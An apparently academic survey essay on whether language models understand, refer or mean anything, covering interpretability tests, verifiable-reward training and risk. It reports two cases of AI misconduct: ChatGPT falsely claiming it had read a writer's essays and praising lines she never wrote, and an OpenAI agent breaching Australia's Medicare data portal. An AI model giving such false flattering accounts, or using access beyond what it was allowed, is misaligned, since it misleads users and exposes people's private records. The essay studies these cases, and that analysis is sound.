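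Now suppose that a model trained on the article produces the same false sentence. The people who wrote its training text used "Peano" to refer to Peano. If the model belongs to their linguistic community, its word refers to him too, even though the model has no access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that the model belongs. Belonging may require an intention to use words as the community does. They warn against making this condition so demanding that it excludes children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community. They leave open whether a model could have a less demanding, implicit intention.

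They end with Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to agree that Izzy's words refer to the outside world. The example is good evidence that isolation does not prevent reference, but weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy has a human mind and presumably wants to get out.

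Mandelkern and Linzen do not argue that models understand. They set aside whether the model itself refers, as opposed to its words, and they allow that the model may be very bad at getting facts right. Although they cite Titus as a sceptic about reference, their conclusion is compatible with hers, because a word can refer regardless of how much its producer understands.

Twin Earth shows how both sides could be right. If one model were trained on everything written on Earth before chemistry, and another on the identical texts from Twin Earth, with the same starting weights and random choices, the two networks would be exactly alike, but "water" in their outputs would refer to different liquids. Titus is right that word statistics do not determine what a word is about, and Mandelkern and Linzen can be right that the word is about something anyway. The difference in reference does not affect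 how either network runs, so inherited reference alone does not show that a model meets the Functioning Criterion. Titus could not use this against models in particular, because the inhabitants of the two planets also behave alike, and they certainly understand.

The two defences of meaning conflict over the word "water". Piantadosi and Hill write that when people discovered water's composition, they enriched their concept of it and even revised what the word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen think scientists discovered what the word had referred to all along. Anyone who wants to accept both accounts has to say where each applies.

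### Søgaard's map of the debate

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) tries to combine them. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and the world. He finds five positions in the literature and adds his own.

| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | Example |
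|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| Relations only | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Internal map | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure resembles the world's | Søgaard's earlier work |
| Inherited reference | Yes | Yes, through the history of the words | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Patrick Butlin |
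| Combined view | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and history | Søgaard |

He places Titus with the "syntax only" group but suspects that its members really accept "relations only". He argues that anyone who denies that models have inferential semantics would have to say that the models memorised all their inferences. That is implausible, because models can handle new text and are too small to memorise all their training data.

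This reading is unfair to Titus's paper. She does not appeal to memorisation, and a model that has learned word statistics can handle new cases, as the word-vector analogies show. She asks defenders to prove that "content-respecting inferential roles" explain a model better than word statistics do, and she finds no strong evidence that they do. She hesitates to grant models even a primitive form of understanding, though Søgaard thinks she would accept that they have it.

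Titus could accept it in a weaker sense. For Søgaard, having inferential semantics amounts to having a world model, which is a broad network of concepts with recognisable relations such as "is a kind of". By this standard, even WordNet, a database of English words, can be a world model. Titus already grants that language models carry information about meaning, so she could also grant that they have semantics in this sense. But hardly anyone thinks that WordNet understands English. Søgaard says in a footnote that "having semantics" can mean producing meaningful words, having meaningful internal states or understanding words, but he then doesn't distinguish between them.

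This also weakens his objections to externalists. He complains that models would inherit reference too easily, since one that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would count as understanding language. That is a good reason not to equate reference with understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen do not equate them. He argues against the "chatbots only" view by imagining a model already so good at dialogue that post-training leaves its weights unchanged. He finds it absurd that only the chatbot would understand when the original model is identical to it. That does seem absurd for understanding, but externalists about reference already accept that two identical speakers can refer to different things, as on Earth and Twin Earth.

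On Søgaard's combined view, some concepts, such as colours, get their reference mainly through internal structure, and others, such as proper names, mainly through history. His evidence for the internal part comes from aligning representations. Researchers can train one set of word vectors on English and another on German and, if the two sets have a similar overall shape, map one onto the other to produce a dictionary. At first they needed a few known translations, such as the numbers from 1 to 50, but later they managed without any. Li and colleagues used similar techniques to align language models with vision models with very little guidance, although the two kinds of model differ in design, data and task. Søgaard argues that none of this would work if language models had learned only how words relate to one another.

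The dictionaries are weaker evidence than Søgaard suggests. English and German speakers live in the same world and write about similar things, so the word statistics of the two languages should have a similar structure. A match between them still connects words only with words. The images are better evidence, because a photograph depends on what was in front of the camera, not on what anyone wrote. Even for the images, Søgaard claims only "weak" reference, which relates words to another representation of the world, not to the world itself.

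Titus could add that the researchers do the matching and the model never uses it. Søgaard replies that models do use the structure that makes the matching possible. For instance, they use differences between vectors to draw analogies. They also perform better when their structure more closely resembles that of other languages or of databases of facts. This is closer to the evidence Titus asks for, because it concerns how a model works. But a correlation with performance does not show that the resemblance causes the better performance. To show that, researchers would have to alter the structure and see what changes.

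### Do words need intentions behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny even that a language model's outputs have meaning. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models lack. Suppose Sita sees a sports bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though another interpretation is more natural.

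They extend the argument to all words, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages and something has to determine which one. In their sense, a speaker has an implicit intention when her thought explains what she says, even if she did not consciously plan it. They also point out, against Mandelkern and Linzen, that Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name as she received it. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are not using it to refer to the emperor. They think chatbots' text seems meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote it and choose the interpretation most useful to them. They call this "ersatz meaning".

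Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against models rests on a technical mistake. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment, so nothing inside the model could settle which is meant. This is true only at the point where the text enters the network. As Millière and Buckner explain, each later layer revises a word's vector based on the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how training separates "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" from "racket" near "din" and "banging", and they cite evidence that models distinguish word senses. If a state corresponding to the animal sense leads a model to write "bat", the model has something close to an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it. They could still object that nothing makes this state about animals,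 but they would need a separate argument about content to show that.

Stone and Stojnić also deny that meaning requires intentions. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats". The sentence is false, and the contestant loses the point, although they never intended to say "rats". On Stone and Stojnić's account, the word is "rats" because the speaker's language system selected that item from its store, and the item has the right history. Models also select items that they acquired from human usage, so the words they produce are English words with the usual meanings. This account also covers Sita's remark, since her language system presumably selected the word for the animal.

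Slips of the tongue show that a speaker need not intend the particular word that comes out. But the contestant did intend to say something in English, so the slip does not show that something with no intentions at all could produce meaningful English. Stone and Stojnić address this by comparing language models to chess programs, whose outputs are moves in a game although the programs do not intentionally follow the rules. The comparison is persuasive, and it also implies that meaningful output shows little about the system that produces it. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)*, reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of reference. Green argues that models can perform what the philosopher J. L. Austin called phatic acts, which are, roughly, rudimentary acts of uttering words as words of a language, and that words used this way carry their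 usual meaning.

Stone and Stojnić consider meaning "a low bar". They do not attribute minds or rationality to chatbots, and they leave aside whether a chatbot itself means anything by its words. They want to treat outputs as meaningful partly so that they can criticise them. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose among her essays, it claimed to have read every word and praised lines she had not written. Calling those statements false treats them as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that such criticism is part of the reader's pretence, but that would make it harder to explain what ChatGPT got wrong.

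Stone and Stojnić count Titus among those who deny that chatbot outputs are meaningful. They have some reason to, since she writes that these models do not "function to represent or produce meaningful text". But she does not argue from a lack of intentions, and her argument supports only the weaker claim that meaning does not help explain how the models produce their text. ChatGPT's statement that it had read the essays can be a meaningful but false English sentence even if nothing in ChatGPT was sensitive to what reading is.

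## How should AI capabilities and risks be judged if behaviour does not show understanding?

Whether anything inside a language model is sensitive to what its words mean is an empirical question. Titus advises anyone who claims that an AI system understands to analyse how its developers trained it and how it functions, compare it with what researchers know about mental representation, and rule out simpler and less exciting explanations first.

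### Changing a network to see how it works

Titus recommends causal abstraction analysis, which tests whether a simpler model correctly describes how a network works. Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and a researcher guesses that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. The test has three steps.

1. The researcher writes the guess down as a causal model, with a variable for the sum of the first two numbers.
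2. The researcher looks for a part of the network whose activity could correspond to that variable.
3. The researcher changes that activity and watches the output. For example, the network adds 4, 5 and 6, and the researcher copies the activity that should stand for 9 into a second run, in which the network is adding 1, 2 and 3. If the guess is right, the second run gives 12 (9 + 3) and not 6.

Titus discusses a 2021 study in which Atticus Geiger and colleagues examined BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. They had trained it further on pairs of sentences built from templates and labelled with their logical relation. Parts of the network matched a model that works out the relation step by step from the sentences' structure.

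Her first objection is that a good match is not enough, because word statistics and meaning are so closely correlated that a model whose variables follow word statistics might match the network as well or better. Geiger and colleagues had not ruled this out. Her second objection is that the researchers had used labels to train BERT to detect a particular semantic structure, so finding traces of it is weak evidence of what a language model learns from predicting text. Nobody could label every meaning that a general chatbot seems to handle.

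Later mathematical work supports the first objection. Step two needs a map between the variables and the network's activity, and the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the map can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm. They also perfectly matched untrained language models, whose weights were random, to an algorithm for completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The models could not complete these sentences, but they matched the algorithm because the map itself performed the computation.

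Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only simple maps, which means assuming that networks store information in a simple way. The proof doesn't favour the Statistical Hypothesis either, because a word-statistics model would match any network if the maps were unlimited.

### What later tests found

A 2025 Anthropic study largely avoids the second objection because it examined the company's own general-purpose chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activity down into "features", patterns that become active for recognisable things such as Texas. In the main example, described in *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model is given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and answers "Austin". It seemed to get there in two steps, first from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and a feature for naming capitals to Austin. The researchers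 checked this by replacing the Texas features with California features, and the answer changed to "Sacramento", as the blogger ht0324 recounts in a review of the study. In another test, they replaced the features for "antonym" with those for "synonym", and the model answered "little" when asked for the opposite of "small".

The first result rules out the simple explanation that the model had merely learned to produce "Austin" after text about Dallas and capitals. A more elaborate statistical explanation is still possible. The "Texas" features may track which words tend to occur near the word "Texas", and the model may link two associations together. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that has the causal effects, from its content, which is what the state is about.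 The replacement test identifies a vehicle, but it doesn't settle whether the content is a place or the distribution of a word. Williams and colleagues list that question among those researchers still need to investigate.

Anthropic also found features that English, French and Chinese share. These are harder to explain statistically. "Small" and its translations have different neighbouring words, so an explanation that avoids meaning has to say that one feature tracks several patterns, for words that happen to mean the same thing. Titus could reply that these patterns have a similar structure in every language, so a network could save space by storing them together. That is possible, but her explanation is no longer obviously the simpler one. The study's main weakness is that, by the researchers' estimate, their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they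 tried.

The clearest evidence comes from *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they flipped a disc in this internal record, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, and the average number of wrong predictions per board fell from about 2.6 to about 0.1. Some of the altered boards could never arise in a real game, so the training lists could not have included them. These results are hard to explain if the network learned only which moves tend to follow which.

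Millière and Buckner add that later researchers could read the board with a simple linear map, which largely answers the worry raised by Sutter and colleagues. But they report that Othello-GPT seems to rely on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent procedure. In 2026 they still consider it controversial whether ordinary language models use internal structures that correspond to the real world in this way.

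They also describe a test that uses a model's mistakes to get closer to the content of its internal states. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether the model internally represents the subject as plural, change that representation to singular, and see whether the verb changes too. If it does, the best explanation of the mistake is that the model misrepresented the subject as plural, and this explanation refers to what the internal state stands for.

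The Functioning Criterion now seems to be met for some contents, at least on the lenient reading Titus adopts for the sake of argument. The strongest cases are positions on an Othello board and the values of variables in simple programs. A few geographical facts and relations like "opposite of" are plausible but less certain. There is no comparable evidence for being a feminist, being a gift or most other things people talk about. Titus also requires that relations of meaning "typically" drive what a system does, so a few successful tests do not show that a whole chatbot meets the criterion. But they count against the general claim that models trained on text track only word statistics.

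### Answers that a program can check

OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's training lacked a source of truth. Since Titus wrote, developers have partly filled this gap by also training models on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how a Chinese company did this. The company's model wrote out long workings for mathematics and coding problems and earned a reward when the final answer was right. One version used no worked examples from people, and its score on a US mathematics competition exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

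These problems have a standard of correctness that does not depend on whether a human rater finds an answer plausible. Titus can therefore no longer argue that the training only rewards predicting text or pleasing people. But the program checks only the answer, and rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that a model reaches them by steps that make sense. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the validity of a model's written working had surprisingly little to do with whether its answer was right. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical working. Many questions, such as whether a toy is a suitable gift for a colleague's child, also have no such check.

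New mathematics produced by AI is a harder challenge to Titus's view. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture was, roughly, that in many-dimensional versions of solids like the cube, one can always get from any corner to any other along a fairly small number of edges. The mathematician Gil Kalai described the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (November 2026). The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so its success does not depend on fooling human readers with fluent text, as ELIZA's did.

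Titus accepts that behaviour could count against her view if word statistics could not plausibly explain it, and this disproof is a strong candidate for such behaviour. The model could not have copied it, since nobody had settled the conjecture before, and text that merely resembled earlier proofs would almost certainly contain a gap.

Titus has a possible reply in a note to her 2020 paper, where she writes (as Miracchi) that it is "no accident" that the most convincing computational accounts of thinking concern mathematical content. Formal proofs are designed so that formal relations between symbols match relations of meaning, which lets a computer check a step by its form alone. Success in mathematics might then reveal little about situations where no such match exists, such as her example of the dinner invitation. This reply defends her 2020 view of agency but not the Statistical Hypothesis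 about these models, because if a model finds a new proof by tracking which steps are valid, it is tracking something other than where words occur.

### Capability is a separate question

One can accept that a model can do mathematics without deciding whether it understands mathematics. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". They replace "tried" with a condition suited to machine learning. On this account, a model can have a capability whether or not the meanings of its internal states explain its success.

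The account also helps with interpreting tests. A model may answer a question correctly by luck or because the question was in its training data, and it may fail only because the tester asked in the wrong way. Millière and Buckner therefore recommend testing models with new problems and controlled variations. If a model solves a puzzle but fails when someone changes an irrelevant detail, it probably lacks the general capability that its first answer suggested.

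Titus has no reason to reject any of this. She calls language models an impressive advance and finds their possible uses exciting. Her 2024 paper does not imply that AI systems are incapable of difficult work.

Tests of this kind can also reveal something about a model's inner workings. Williams and colleagues say it is misleading to sharply divide the study of behaviour from the study of mechanisms, because different procedures tend to fail in different ways. One good performance is weak evidence of which procedure a model uses, but a pattern of successes and failures across well-chosen tests can narrow the possibilities considerably. Researchers can get this evidence even when a company does not let them examine its model's internal activity.

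### Anthropomorphism and over-trust

Titus has written little about risk. Her main statement is a warning at the end of the 2024 paper that attributing understanding to AI systems without good reason could have serious social and ethical effects. People might treat the systems as human, or be too ready to trust that their answers are meaningful or truthful.

She also discussed AI on the podcast *Ethical Machines*, in an episode called *AI is Not Intelligent* that its host re-aired in April 2025. In the episode description, Blackman asks whether AI understands or is "just really good at statistics" but does not mention risk. Her ConnectSafely biography describes her policy work at Meta but does not give her views on risk. Meta's positions are not evidence of what she thinks.

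There is good evidence for the first danger. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more attributed more to it. This does not show that using a chatbot causes the belief, because people who already think of it as conscious may enjoy talking to it more. A post on the Blog of the APA, *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024), borrows Titus's term to say that the systems have become much better at "meaning-semblant" behaviour but have not come closer to being persons.

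Over-trust is easier to measure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It measures how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, out of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The figures below come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Month | Guessed when it did not have the right answer |
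|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

These figures support the warning, because a user who asks either of the first two models something it cannot answer correctly is about as likely to get a confident mistake as an "I don't know". They are not overall error rates, since a model that answers most questions correctly can often guess on the rest and still rarely be wrong.

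The table also shows the limits of using a lack of understanding to explain over-trust. If none of the four models understands anything, that cannot be why one guesses about fifteen times as often as another. Users need to know how often a particular model guesses, and they cannot learn this from the general claim that language models lack understanding.

Anthropic's study suggests one way such differences could arise. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default, and features for familiar names switched off that default. When the researchers activated those features for an invented person, the model made up facts about him. This resembles Titus's suggestion that post-training adds a fairly separate mechanism for withholding answers, although the evidence she gave for it was mistaken. The mechanism appears to respond to whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model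 has the facts.

### Harm without understanding

Some people who doubt that AI is intelligent take this as reassurance about its dangers. In 2024 Blackman advertised another episode of the podcast as explaining why AI is not intelligent and why it poses no existential threat. Titus does not connect the two claims in her papers, and the second does not follow from the first.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An agent needs certain technical capabilities and a connection to a portal to get into it, but it does not need to understand what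 a medical record is or why people want theirs kept private. An agent without that understanding might even be more dangerous, because it would lack one reason to stop.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), whose contributors include the philosopher Peter Railton, defines agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. The definition covers the agent that breached the portal, whether or not it understood anything. Agency in this sense is enough to cause harm, though it is much weaker than the intelligent agency that Titus described in 2020.

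Denying that such systems understand could still make a practical difference in three areas. These are inferences from Titus's position, not claims she has made.

Knowing whether a model relies on word statistics or tracks meaning could help predict its failures. If it relies on word statistics, it should do worst on rare subjects. Titus gives an informal example: when she asked ChatGPT to summarise part of a draft, it gave too much weight to the term "representation" and expanded her abbreviation SOM as "Statistical Outcome Models", a phrase she had never used. If a model tracks meaning, a specific mistake, such as taking a private portal for a public one, should explain some of its failures, and correcting that mistake should correct the behaviour. Developers do not know which kind of failure to expect from a given agent, so they have reason to test for both.

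It would also affect judgements about intent. If nothing in the agent represented the portal as off limits, the agent did not mean to trespass, although the records were just as exposed. Nobody can yet settle such questions reliably by looking inside a model. Millière and Buckner describe programs trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. These programs did worse than chance on negations of the same statements, so they had probably learned something other than truth. Williams and colleagues likewise leave open whether today's leading models have the mental states needed for lying. Meanwhile, an investigator can establish what instructions and access an agent had, what it did and whether its reports were accurate. Those facts help prevent a repeat whether or not the agent intended anything.

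Finally, it makes little sense to blame a system that understands nothing, which suggests that people are responsible for what it does. Courts can reach this conclusion without a theory of understanding. As Blackman recounts, Air Canada blamed its chatbot for giving false information about bereavement fares and lost the lawsuit. It is harder to say which people are responsible when an agent does something nobody asked for. In another episode of the podcast, the philosopher Fabio Tollon points out that, on traditional theories, people are to blame only for actions they understand and control, and that AI systems challenge both conditions. Tollon therefore distinguishes being responsible for a harm from being answerable for it. On that approach, a developer might be obliged to explain to the public what its agent did, even if nobody at the company foresaw it.
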